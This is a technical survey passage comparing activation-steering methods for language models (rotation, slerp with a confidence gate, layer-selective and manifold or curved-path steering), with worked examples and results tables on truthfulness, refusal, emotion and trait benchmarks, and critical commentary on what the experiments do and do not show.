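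Even with a much stronger addition, ITI corrected fewer of Llama 2's answers than pseudo-rotation and spoiled more. At its recommended strength of 15, ITI corrected 6.4% of answers and spoiled 2.2%. At a strength of 200, it corrected 14.2% but spoiled 20.1%. Pseudo-rotation corrected 28.9% and spoiled 6.6%. It also left Llama 2's perplexity on Wikipedia text at 13.7, while ITI raised it to 14.2 at strength 15 and to 134 at strength 50. Part of pseudo-rotation's advantage may come from its probe, because the method leaves an activation unchanged whenever the probe predicts "true".

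### Angular Steering: one plane for the whole model

The method in Vu and Nguyen's *Angular Steering* needs no trained networks. It turns activations within a single plane, which stays the same for every prompt and every layer. The first axis of the plane, b₁, is the concept direction that they select from the candidates at different layers. The second axis captures how those candidates vary. They apply PCA to the candidates, take the first component p, remove its part along b₁, and scale what remains to length one:

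b₂ = (p − (p · b₁) b₁) / ‖p − (p · b₁) b₁‖

The part of an activation that lies in this plane is

q = (x · b₁) b₁ + (x · b₂) b₂

To steer to an angle θ, the method replaces q with a vector of the same length at that angle:

x − q + ‖q‖ (cos(θ) b₁ + sin(θ) b₂)

Suppose b₁ = (1, 0, 0), b₂ = (0, 1, 0) and x = (3, 4, 12), which has norm 13. Then q = (3, 4, 0), with length 5. Steering to 0, 90 and 180 degrees gives (5, 0, 12), (0, 5, 12) and (−5, 0, 12) respectively, all with norm 13. The last coordinate, which stands in for the thousands of other dimensions in a real model, stays at 12.

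This construction also limits how strong the concept can become. The highest score x can reach is 5/13, or about 0.38, because only the part of length 5 can turn toward b₁. An activation that lies mostly outside the plane changes little at any rotation angle.

Adaptive Angular Steering adds a mask m, which is 1 if x · b₁ is positive and 0 otherwise:

x + m [‖q‖ (cos(θ) b₁ + sin(θ) b₂) − q]

The activation (3, 4, 12) rotates as before, but (−3, 4, 12) is unchanged. This condition suits a researcher who wants to weaken a concept, because it limits the edit to activations that already point toward the concept. To strengthen a concept where it is absent, the researcher would have to change the condition.

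Vu and Nguyen rotate the output of the normalization layer before every attention layer and MLP. This changes the input to that attention layer or MLP but not the residual stream, which carries the original activation forward, so they have to repeat the rotation at each layer.

They rejected the more obvious plane, the one that contains x and the concept direction s, partly because it differs for each activation and may contain other strong features. When they steered Qwen2.5 7B to 36 angles around the circle, the average perplexity of its text was 2.1 with the fixed plane and 4.8 with the plane of x and s. The maximum was 2.7 with the fixed plane and 33.5 with the other. But the same angle is a much stronger edit in the plane of x and s. Steering to 0 degrees there turns the whole activation into r s, which erases v, while the fixed plane leaves most of the activation unchanged. The comparison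 therefore shows that a badly chosen angle does less damage in the fixed plane, but not that the fixed plane does less damage for the same change in concept score.

Rotation did about as well as carefully tuned addition on refusal, the behavior that Vu and Nguyen studied most. They also tried to control two pairs of emotions, happiness versus sadness and anger versus calm. They steered models on everyday instructions at 10-degree intervals, and another language model scored the emotion in the replies. The happiness score was low at 0 degrees, climbed gradually until 140 degrees, and fell between 290 and 310 degrees. The anger score was high until 50 degrees, fell between 60 and 120 degrees, stayed low until 180 degrees, and then rose again.

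In the happiness experiment, a model was asked how it was feeling at different rotation angles. At 0 degrees it replied that it was "just numb". Its reply was melancholic at 50 degrees and content at 100, and at 230 degrees it said it was "absolutely fabulous and full of joy". The gradual change supports using an angle as the control, but the experiment didn't test addition, so it can't show that rotation gives finer control than addition does.

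### What happened to the models' other abilities

An edit that successfully changes emotion may still make a model worse at mathematics. Vu and Nguyen tested adaptive steering on six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They ran benchmarks on school science, arithmetic, common sense and general knowledge, each shortened to 100 questions, at every 10 degrees around the circle.

Accuracy stayed close to normal at most angles and sometimes rose slightly. The main exception was Qwen2.5 3B, which did worse on all the benchmarks between 160 and 280 degrees. Smaller losses could have gone unnoticed in the other models, since a score on 100 questions has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points.

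Without the adaptive mask, both 3B models often produced incoherent text over a wide range of angles. Qwen2.5 3B sometimes refused in Chinese when the prompt was in English, and Llama 3.2 3B refused in various languages. The models with 7 billion parameters or more stayed coherent at every angle. Vu and Nguyen suggest that smaller models have less room for separate features, so several features share the steering plane and rotate together. The adaptive mask brought perplexity closer to normal. The rotation preserved the norm exactly even when the text was incoherent, so a constant norm is not enough to keep a model coherent.

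### Choosing which layers to rotate

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, blame such failures on steering in every layer. In the early layers of Qwen2.5 7B, two contrasting groups of prompts had nearly the same component along the concept direction. In the middle layers, one group's component was positive on average and the other's was negative. Dang and Ngo therefore rotate only in layers where the two averages have opposite signs.

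The signs matter because rotation turns activations about the origin. Adding 5 s raises the component along s by 5 wherever the origin lies, but for rotation, a component of zero is neutral. The rule can exclude useful layers for the same reason. In the earlier grammatical gender example, the averages were 6 for masculine nouns and 10 for feminine ones. The direction separates the groups, but the rule would skip that layer because both averages are positive.

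Dang and Ngo compared the methods on 100 grade-school mathematics problems, with each method at its most effective angle.

| Model | No steering | Angular Steering | Adaptive Angular Steering | Selective Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 64% | 88% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88% | 0% | 85% | 88% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 70% | 0% | 8% | 69% |

Selective Steering kept nearly all of each model's accuracy. Dang and Ngo attribute this partly to exact preservation of the norm, but Angular Steering also preserves the norm exactly. They claim it doesn't, but their proof shows only that steering to 0 degrees changes the activation, not that it changes the activation's length. In the example above, (3, 4, 12) became (5, 0, 12), and both have norm 13.

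Angular Steering turns an activation *to* an angle, while Selective Steering turns it *by* an angle. Turning (3, 4, 12) and (4, 3, 12) to 0 degrees in the plane of the first two coordinates makes both (5, 0, 12). Turning them by 0 degrees changes neither, and turning them by any other angle keeps them distinct. In a further experiment, Dang and Ngo applied both formulas with the same angle and credited norm preservation for the difference in results. But the same angle produces different edits under the two formulas, so the experiment provides no evidence about the effect of preserving the norm. The choice of layers and the switch from "to" to "by" are better explanations for the results in the table.

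### Spherical Steering and slerp

You and colleagues rotate each activation in the plane that contains it and the concept direction, the option that Vu and Nguyen rejected. Their method, Spherical Steering, uses slerp, short for spherical linear interpolation, which Shoemake introduced for computer animation in 1985 and which image generators also use. Let u = x / r be the activation scaled to length one, and let θ = arccos(c) be its angle from s. To move a fraction f of the way to s, compute

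u′ = [sin((1 − f) θ) u + sin(f θ) s] / sin(θ)

and multiply by r to restore the norm. At f = 0 the activation stays where it is, and at f = 1 it points exactly along s. In between, it turns by f θ, so equal steps in f produce equal turns. A straight line from u to s would cut through the inside of the sphere instead. If u and s are perpendicular, for example, the midpoint of that line has length 0.71.

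Take the activation with norm 10 and concept score 0.1 again. Its angle from s is 84.3 degrees. Turning it by 25.4 degrees, about 30% of the way, leaves 58.9 degrees, and the cosine of that angle is 0.52. The two weights are

sin(58.9°) / sin(84.3°) = 0.861 and sin(25.4°) / sin(84.3°) = 0.430

Multiplying by the norm gives the new activation, 0.861 x + 4.30 s. Its part along s is 0.861 × 1 + 4.30 = 5.16, and the part unrelated to the concept shrinks from 9.95 to 8.56. Adding 5 s to the original activation gives the same cosine similarity with s, but it raises the part along s to 6 and leaves the unrelated part at 9.95.

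| Edit | Part along s | Part unrelated to s | Norm | Concept score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 9.95 | 10.0 | 0.10 |
| Add 5 s | 6.00 | 9.95 | 11.6 | 0.52 |
| Slerp, about 30% of the way | 5.16 | 8.56 | 10.0 | 0.52 |

Both edited activations point in the same direction. Addition makes the activation longer and leaves the part outside the concept direction unchanged, while slerp shrinks that part by 14% to preserve the activation's original length.

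An activation of norm 40 with the same initial score would also go to 0.52. Activations with different initial scores still end up with different scores. Turning 30% of the way takes a score of −0.5 to 0.10 and a score of 0.5 to 0.74. The same fraction produces a larger turn for an activation that starts further from the direction.

### The gate

Turning every token would disturb some that need no correction, so You and colleagues make f depend on the concept score. Their formula, which they call a confidence gate, comes from the von Mises–Fisher distribution, the bell curve on the unit sphere that Nguyen and Leng used to estimate directions. Its density at u, for a mean direction m, is proportional to

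exp(κ m · u)

A larger κ concentrates the distribution more tightly around m. You and colleagues use s as the mean direction for truthful answers and −s for false ones. They convert the two densities into probabilities that add up to one, then subtract the truthful probability from the false one:

δ = (e^(−κc) − e^(κc)) / (e^(−κc) + e^(κc)) = −tanh(κ c)

The result is close to −1 for an activation that points toward s and close to 1 for one that points away. The fraction to turn is then

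f = α (δ − β) / (1 − β) if δ > β, and f = 0 otherwise

Here β sets how selective the gate is, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the largest possible turn.

Suppose κ = 20, β = 0.3 and α = 0.8. An activation with a score of 0.1 has δ = −0.96 and doesn't turn. An activation with a score of −0.05 has δ = 0.76, so it turns 53% of the way, to a score of 0.72. The gate can therefore leave the activation that started out less aligned with the truthful direction far more aligned with it than the other.

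The threshold in this example is a score of about −0.015. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of 0.016, so the gate can produce a large turn from a score that could easily arise by chance. The distribution mainly supplies the shape of the curve. You et al. suggest fixing κ at a constant such as 20 instead of estimating it from the activations, and another steep S-shaped function of the score would probably have much the same effect.

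### How well Spherical Steering worked

You and colleagues estimated directions from correct and incorrect answers to each benchmark's own training questions and tested them on other questions. They compared their method with ITI and with contrastive activation addition (CAA), the method of Panickssery and colleagues. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

| Measure | No steering | CAA | ITI | Spherical Steering |
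|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 34.15% | 35.99% | 37.70% | 49.95% |
| TruthfulQA, truthful-and-informative score | 48.24% | 49.66% | 40.31% | 54.63% |
| COPA, choosing a cause or effect | 83% | 84% | 83% | 95% |
| StoryCloze, choosing a story's ending | 74.72% | 79.02% | 75.12% | 89.08% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 60.60% | 60.70% | 60.90% | 62.05% |

The truthful-and-informative score measures answers that the model writes itself. One language model judges whether each answer is true, another judges whether it is informative, and the score is the product of the two percentages. Spherical Steering increased the share of informative answers from 58.6% to 66.6%, but the share of truthful answers went from 82.3% to 82.1%. The model became much better at picking the true answer from a list, but the answers it wrote did not become more truthful. On Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the share of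 truthful answers did rise, from 83.7% to 88.0%.

The COPA test had only 100 questions, so the improvement amounts to 12 more correct answers. StoryCloze is stronger evidence because it had 1,511 questions and accuracy rose by 14 points. In a separate experiment on TruthfulQA, steering two layers instead of one raised the truthful-and-informative score for free-form answers from 52.2% to 73.9%, but raised multiple-choice accuracy (MC1) only from 45.4% to 47.6%. With four layers, MC1 fell to 41.4%.

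Unlike the additive methods, Spherical Steering rotates activations and uses a gate. You et al. tested rotation without the gate in a second comparison with CAA, at ten strengths in layer 14 of the Llama model. They measured effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions a set of activations spreads across. It falls if steering pushes all activations toward the same vector. When both methods had lowered effective rank by about 50, rotation's multiple-choice accuracy was 8 to 10 points higher. Rotation also improved free-form answers over a wide range of strengths, while addition left them about the same or made them worse.

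This is their best evidence for rotation itself, but it doesn't show that preserving the norm caused the advantage. Addition can reach the same direction for any one activation, so the advantage could come from preserving the length or from how a fixed fraction distributes the change among tokens. Aparin and Gaintseva later compared the methods at matched concept scores and found that strict norm preservation can increase perplexity at high strength.

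In a test on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the gate mattered most when the rotation was strong. Rotation without a gate still beat the additive methods, but the quality of its free-form answers fell sharply once α exceeded 0.6. With the gate, quality stayed stable even at α = 1. Multiple-choice accuracy peaked at α = 0.8 with the gate and 0.7 without it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), which uses a similar gated rotation, warns that some of its steering results mix the effects of the rotation and the gate because it did not test an ungated version.

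### Fixed length does not protect the content

The clearest sign of damage comes from Llama 3.1 8B, a base model that was not trained to follow instructions. You et al. steered it at layer 24 and increased α, keeping the gate on with a permissive threshold of β = −0.05.

| Strength α | MC1 | Truthful answers | Informative answers | Truthful-and-informative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 27.05% | 37.85% | 95.76% | 36.24% |
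| 0.4 | 32.44% | 48.83% | 96.52% | 47.13% |
| 0.5 | 33.90% | 59.20% | 91.71% | 54.29% |
| 0.6 | 37.09% | 75.44% | 71.56% | 53.98% |
| 0.8 | 44.43% | 93.56% | 25.34% | 23.70% |
| 1.0 | 46.15% | 96.93% | 11.73% | 11.37% |

At full strength, almost every answer was truthful but few were informative. The prompt included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, so a model could score as truthful by declining every question. The scores are consistent with the model declining most questions, although vague answers would produce similar scores. Multiple-choice accuracy kept rising because it depends only on the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers.

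Slerp can erase an activation's content while preserving its norm. At f = 1 in the slerp formula, the weight on u is zero and the result is r s, which has the original length but loses whatever v encoded about the question. Later layers can recover some of this information from other tokens if those tokens' activations have not been rotated as far. Addition never shrinks v in absolute terms, but a large coefficient makes its share of the normalized input equally small. Both methods therefore need a limit on the concept score, which preserving the norm does not provide.

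### Rotating toward several directions

Rotation is harder to apply to several concepts at once. Additions can happen in any order, because the sum a₁ s₁ + a₂ s₂ is the same. Rotations at fixed length interfere with each other. Suppose a first rotation has raised an activation's score on one concept to 0.52, and its score on a second, perpendicular concept is 0.1. Turning the activation 30% of the way toward the second concept multiplies its components perpendicular to that concept by 0.86, which lowers the first score to about 0.44.

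Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?*, avoid this by combining the directions before rotating. They remove the part of each direction that lies along u, scale what is left to length one, and take a weighted sum. If g is that sum scaled to length one, a single turn by an angle θ gives

r (cos(θ) u + sin(θ) g)

One method rotates activations to make models respond more safely to prompts that involve several kinds of harm. The weight for each kind of harm depends on whether the activation has a higher cosine similarity to the average activation for unsafe examples or to the average for safe ones. The same weights determine the angle, so an activation that resembles none of the unsafe averages isn't rotated.

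Wang and colleagues' rotation method raised the average rate of safe responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct across seven categories of harm from 72.4% to 92.7%. CAA, which adds a direction, reached 87.1%. Two other rotation methods reached 77.2% and 78.8%, so preserving the norm was not enough to beat addition. The advantage of Wang and colleagues' method may come more from how it chooses the direction and the angle for each prompt than from preserving the norm.

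## The case for following curved paths

Addition moves an activation along a straight line, and rotation moves it along an arc on a sphere centered at the origin. Both treat a concept as a single direction, with less of the concept at one end and more at the other. This works better for sentiment than for the days of the week, which repeat in a cycle.

Some researchers therefore think that certain concepts form curves or surfaces in latent space, and that an edit should follow them. A straight line between two points on a curve leaves the curve, and an arc of the sphere usually does too. The edited activation then takes on values that the model rarely or never produces on its own, and the output may be unpredictable. Researchers usually call such a curve or surface a manifold. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) calls that word "partly convention"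 and "partly hope", because it is still an open question whether real activations fit the mathematical definition.

### The circle of weekdays

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) give the best-known example in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They used sparse autoencoders to find features, grouped those whose directions had high cosine similarity, and plotted the part of the activations that each group accounted for. In GPT-2 small, the plot for one group showed the days of the week in order around a circle. Plots for other groups showed the same for the months and for the years of the twentieth century, and Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

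Two unrelated concepts would also need two coordinates, so Engels and colleagues defined a truly multi-dimensional feature as one that no rotation or shift of the axes can split into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. For example, a location could be split into independent parts, latitude and longitude. The coordinates of points on a circle of radius 1 are dependent however the axes are turned, because a horizontal coordinate of 1 forces the vertical coordinate to be 0.

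They also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models worked out problems such as which day comes two days after Monday. The results indicated that both models use the circles for this arithmetic.

A circle lies in a plane, so a few directions together still contain it, and Engels and colleagues call it linear in that sense. But a single direction can't represent the whole concept. If the days are evenly spaced around the circle, the step from Monday to Tuesday has a cosine similarity of only 0.62 with the step from Tuesday to Wednesday, and −0.90 with the step from Thursday to Friday. A vector that moves Monday forward by a day would therefore push Thursday backward.

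### Why straight lines and slerp miss the circle

Place the seven days evenly around a circle of radius 1. Neighbors are 360/7 = 51.4 degrees apart, and Monday and Thursday, three steps apart, are separated by 154.3 degrees. The midpoint of the straight line between them lies at a distance from the center of

cos(154.3° / 2) = 0.22

No day of the week is close to that point. The nearest two, Tuesday and Wednesday, are each 0.81 away from it, and the farthest, Saturday, is 1.22 away. Shorter moves stay much closer to the circle.

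| Steps between the days | Angle | Distance of the midpoint from the center |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.4° | 0.90 |
| 2 | 102.9° | 0.62 |
| 3 | 154.3° | 0.22 |

Suppose the model scores each day by the dot product of the activation with that day's position on the circle. Suppose also that the log-odds of Tuesday over Monday are 4, or odds of about 55 to 1, halfway along the arc from Monday to Thursday. The midpoint of the straight line between them lies in the same direction from the center, but its dot products are all 0.22 times as large, so the log-odds fall to 0.9, or odds of about 2.4 to 1. The model still ranks Tuesday and Wednesday first, but by a much smaller margin.

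Slerp doesn't necessarily do any better. It follows arcs centered on the origin, but the weekday circle is generally centered elsewhere, because activations for all seven days share a large component that doesn't depend on the day. Suppose the circle has a radius of 3 and its center is 10 away from the origin, along an axis perpendicular to the circle. All seven days then have the same norm, √(3² + 10²) ≈ 10.4, so they lie on one sphere around the origin, like seven towns on a line of latitude near the North Pole. Between two days on nearly opposite sides of the circle, slerp takes the shortest route over the sphere, which passes close to the pole instead of following the line of latitude.

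Halfway from Monday to Thursday, the slerp path is 0.70 from the axis and the straight line is 0.67 from it, while the days themselves are 3 away. Slerp preserves the norm, but this barely moves the path toward the circle. A rotation around the circle's own center would follow the circle exactly only if the circle were perfect. In Llama 3.1 8B the days are unevenly spaced, and *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports angles of 44 to 60 degrees between neighboring days.

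### Manifold steering

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) fits a flexible curve to the activations instead of assuming a circle. Its main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and simple addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?"

They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt in layer 28 of 32, then used PCA to reduce its 4,096 dimensions to 64. They averaged the activations of all prompts with the same correct answer to get one centroid per answer. They then drew a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of joined cubic pieces, through the centroids. The spline is a closed loop for weekdays and months and an open curve for letters and ages.

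A single number, the intrinsic coordinate, gives a position along the spline. Let S(u) be the point at coordinate u. To steer from a centroid h₀ to a centroid h₁, with coordinates u₀ and u₁, the two methods compute

straight line: (1 − t) h₀ + t h₁

curve: S((1 − t) u₀ + t u₁)

as t goes from 0 to 1. If Monday has coordinate 0 and Thursday has coordinate 3, the halfway point on the curve has coordinate 1.5, between Tuesday and Wednesday. Manifold steering replaces the activation's 64 PCA components with those of this point and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

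Wurgaft and colleagues drew a second curve through the model's average predictions for each answer. Each prediction is a list of probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens combined. They measured the distance between two predictions by taking the square root of every probability, computing the ordinary distance between the two resulting lists, and dividing by √2. This is the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 to 1. They checked whether distances between activations matched distances along the curve of predictions.

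The table gives these correlations and the steering results. Departure is the distance of the steered predictions from the curve of natural predictions, summed over the path, so lower is better.

| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight lines | Departure, manifold steering | Departure, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
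| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because both curves pass through the same answers in the same order. If the answers are roughly evenly spaced along each curve, distances along one will correlate almost perfectly with distances along the other, whatever shapes the curves have.

Steering along the curve moved probability steadily from one day to the next, while steering along the straight line made it jump between days that are not adjacent, which Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation. Near the middle of some straight paths, the combined probability of tokens unrelated to the concept exceeded that of any single answer.

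These jumps probably occur because each day also has its own component outside the plane of the circle. A flat circle would not produce them, since a straight line across it still passes the days' directions in order. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday has half of Monday's component and half of Thursday's, but none of Tuesday's or Wednesday's. The spline passes through every centroid, so it includes each day's component in turn.

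Similar jumps appeared in a small network trained to predict video frames of a car in a valley. Partway along a straight line between two positions, the car looked blurred or had no clear location, then appeared at the destination. Along the curve, it drove smoothly up the hill. Manifold steering also worked on a surface. After reading a long random walk over words that the researchers had assigned to a 5 × 5 grid, Llama arranged its activations for those words in a similar grid. Steering along one dimension of the fitted surface changed either the row or the column and hardly affected the other.

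### How much of the gain comes from the curve

The two methods in the language experiments differ in more than the shape of the path. Manifold steering replaces 64 components of the activation, while the straight-line method replaces all 4,096 dimensions with a blend of two averages, which erases whatever was specific to the prompt. The additive methods that most researchers use would keep that information, so this baseline is more destructive than they are.

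Wurgaft and colleagues ran another test that avoids this mismatch. They started from a straight path, allowed 32 of the 64 components to vary, and had an optimizer adjust the path until the model's predictions followed the natural ones. The optimizer had no information about the spline, but its path ended up closer to the spline than the straight line was. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the optimized weekday paths scored 0.77, compared with 0.42 for straight lines. For ages, the scores were 0.47 and 0.24. Many different activations could in principle produce the same prediction, so the optimizer's move toward the spline is evidence that the curve matters for the model's predictions.

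Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, compared a straight line with a spline on the same four tasks, and the difference almost disappeared when both were restricted to 64 components. Both had a departure score of 0.101 on weekdays, and the straight line did slightly better on months and ages. But neither path steered the model well. On weekdays, the most probable token was a day at only about 5% of the points along the spline and 4% along the straight line. Two methods that barely work can easily get similar scores, so this comparison doesn't settle the question either.

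### A path without labeled centroids

Manifold steering requires a researcher to label the prompts by answer, put the answers in order, and decide whether the curve closes. Oozeer and colleagues' method needs only a list of the possible answer tokens, such as the seven days of the week.

A small network, the encoder, turns each activation into a short code. It is trained to make the distance between two codes equal the Hellinger distance between the model's predictions for the two activations. The length of a path can then be measured by how much the prediction changes along it, so a step that leaves the prediction unchanged adds almost no length. To steer between two activations, an optimizer starts with a straight line and shifts its intermediate points until the path is as short as possible by this measure. Such a shortest path is called a geodesic, and a rule for measuring length that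 can vary from place to place is called a Riemannian metric.

The table compares this learned path with the straight line and the spline. The last two columns show the probability of the target answer at the end of the path, where the straight line and the spline meet.

| Task and number of answers | Departure, straight line | Departure, spline | Departure, learned path | Target probability, straight line and spline | Target probability, learned path |
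|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, 7 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 | 4.9% | 20.2% |
| Months, 12 | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 12.8% | 46.7% |
| Letters, 22 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 6.0% | 7.4% |
| Ages, 91 | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 13.8% | 78.5% |

The learned path always made the target more probable, but its predictions were more natural only for weekdays and months. With ages, it reached the target after passing through only 14% of the ages in between, compared with 95% for the spline.

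This comparison has the opposite mismatch to the one in Wurgaft and colleagues' study. The learned path replaces the whole activation, while the straight line and the spline replace only 64 components. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that part of the learned path's advantage in reaching the target comes from this choice. They also trained encoders on the 64 components alone, and none of those they tested steered the model better than the straight line. A straight line and a spline that replace all 4,096 dimensions would make a fairer comparison, which they list as future work.

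### Whether anything lies between Tuesday and Wednesday

A spline through seven weekday centroids comes from data at only those seven points and is interpolated everywhere else. Gupta and colleagues tested whether the model uses the interpolated positions, and concluded that it represents the weekdays as seven separate states that happen to form a circle.

When the activation for a weekday was moved around the ring at constant speed in layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. Tiny changes to the activation in layer 2 also affected layer 28 least at the seven days and more between them. The stable regions around the days extended inward and outward from the ring like the spokes of a wheel.

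When Gupta and colleagues steered in layer 28, where Wurgaft and colleagues had worked, the output changed more smoothly. Gupta and colleagues expect early and middle layers to represent the day and late layers to represent the coming prediction. The smooth transitions in layer 28 may therefore show a gradual change in the model's upcoming output rather than in the day it represents.

If the positions between days meant something, they might represent time of day, with Tuesday evening a little closer to Wednesday. Engels and colleagues had reported such shifts. Gupta and colleagues found them too, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. About 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekdays. Moving the activation along the ring hardly changed the model's prediction of a train's departure hour, while an equally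 large move outside the ring, along the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours.

Uncertainty about the day mostly moved activations along the spokes, toward or away from the center, so it did not fill the gaps between the weekdays either. In tens of thousands of ordinary web passages ending in a weekday, the activations also formed seven clusters with little in between.

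These findings weaken the claim that a curved path stays among natural activations, because most of the weekday curve lies where the model's activations don't occur. The curve still has an advantage over the straight line, since it passes through Tuesday and Wednesday on the way from Monday to Thursday. But a researcher could also produce those days in order without a curve, by moving the activation to each day's centroid in turn.

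### Beliefs about a continuous quantity

The case for a curve should be stronger when the concept varies continuously. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely matched the distribution. Varying either the mean or the standard deviation of the distribution moved the model's activations along smooth curves.

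No single direction captured the mean. A probe trained to separate lists with a mean of 300 from lists with a mean of 350 worked for nearby means, but was less accurate for more distant ones. The cosine similarity between the probe directions for two means also declined smoothly as the gap between the means grew.

Sarfati and colleagues then tried to move the model's belief from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500, while keeping the standard deviation at 100. Adding half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300 produced roughly the right mean but spread the predictions much too widely. A spline through the average activations for the means in between kept the spread closer to 100.

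The failure of addition is surprising because this edit was in the last layer, where the theoretical case for addition is strongest. Without the final normalization, moving halfway from one activation to another averages the logarithms of their predictions. If the predictions are bell curves of equal width centered on 300 and 700, the result is a bell curve of the same width centered on 500, so a straight line would be exactly right. The extra spread must come from the normalization step or from predictions that are not quite bell curves, perhaps in their tails.

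In another of their experiments, the numbers in the list suddenly switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700. The model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predictions became much more spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. So the model passes through states with a wide spread even when no one is steering it. A path of constant spread is right for a researcher who wants to change only the mean, but the model does not follow that path when the evidence changes.

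### Curveball steering

Traits such as rudeness or power-seeking usually come only as two groups of examples, without the known order that weekdays and means have. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) develops a steering method for such traits using polynomial kernel PCA. The idea is to extend each activation with products of its coordinates, so that a curve in the original space can become a straight line in the larger one.

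Take two coordinates and products of up to two of them. The vector (x₁, x₂) becomes the list

(x₁², x₂², √2 x₁x₂, √2 x₁, √2 x₂, 1)

The dot product of two such lists always equals (x · y + 1)². For example, both are 36 when x = (1, 2) and y = (3, 1). A computer can therefore work with the long lists without writing them out, which matters because an activation in Llama 3.2 1B has 2,048 coordinates and about 2.1 million products of pairs. This formula is a kernel. Raval and colleagues used kernels with powers of 2 and 3.

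PCA then reduces the long lists to a manageable number of feature coordinates, written φ(x) for an activation x. In these coordinates, Raval and colleagues compute z, the usual mean-difference direction between the two groups of training examples. Steering adds α z to φ(x), where α is the strength.

The result has to become an activation again, and usually no activation matches it exactly. In the example above, a list whose fourth entry is √2 must have 1 as its first entry, but a step along z can change one without the other. Raval and colleagues therefore use an approximate inverse, ψ. Even without steering, ψ(φ(x)) differs from x, because the feature coordinates leave out part of the activation. They keep that missing part, the residual, and add it back at the end:

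new x = ψ(φ(x) + α z) + [x − ψ(φ(x))]

This can be rearranged as x plus the difference between two reconstructions, so curveball steering adds a vector that depends on the activation. With a power of 1, it reduces to ordinary linear steering within the PCA coordinates.

### How well Curveball steering worked

Raval and colleagues argue that activation space is curved. They trained autoencoders on activations for four concepts and estimated a distortion ratio for 500 pairs of activations per concept. The ratio divides the length of the shortest path along the learned surface by the straight-line distance. It was well above 1 in many regions and varied between concepts. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a ratio above 1 can arise without any curvature. They measured the straight-line distance in the autoencoder's compressed space, where training partly determines the scale, and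 the path length also increases wherever the autoencoders disagree with one another.

A synthetic test placed two groups of points on patches of a sphere and varied how sharply the sphere curved. With little curvature, the two methods performed about equally. With strong curvature, linear steering pushed points far off the surface, while Curveball steering strayed about a third as far. In 73% of all conditions, Curveball steering came about as close to the target group as linear steering did, or closer. The test shows that Curveball steering works as intended when the data are curved, but the two methods' edits are not equivalent at the same α, which sets the size of a step in activation space for linear steering and in feature space for Curveball steering.

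The main results come from two small language models. For the first four traits, the table shows the largest percentage-point increase in the probability of the answer that matches the trait. For the last four, it shows the increase in the score, out of 100, that another language model gave to free-form replies.

| Trait | Llama 3.2 1B, Curveball | Llama 3.2 1B, linear | Phi-3.5 mini, Curveball | Phi-3.5 mini, linear |
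|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humor | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |

Curveball steering did better than linear steering on six of the eight traits in Phi-3.5 mini, but on only four in Llama, where linear steering made the model far ruder and funnier. The advantage is clearest on multiple-choice questions. In Phi, linear steering hardly changed those answers, although it strongly changed the tone of free-form replies. The multiple-choice traits may be curved in Phi, or the linear baseline may have used a poor direction or layer for them.

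Raval and colleagues suggest predicting which method will work better from the correlation, across examples, between the size of Curveball's edit and the distance to the paired example from the other group. The correlation was between 0.38 and 0.54 for self-awareness, wealth-seeking and power-seeking, where Curveball steering worked better in Llama. It was −0.42 for corrigibility, where linear steering worked better, and close to zero for most of the tone traits, where the results were mixed. Eight traits are too few to establish the rule, but it would be easy to test on more.

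### Which concepts need a curve

The shape of the path matters only when an edit stops partway. Manifold steering and its straight-line baseline have the same starting and target centroids, so a straight line is enough for a researcher who only wants the model to answer "Thursday". Curves are useful for intermediate values, such as an age of 50 or a slightly warmer color, and for edits whose strength a user adjusts gradually. Even then, a straight line is a good approximation over short distances, as the table of weekday midpoints showed.

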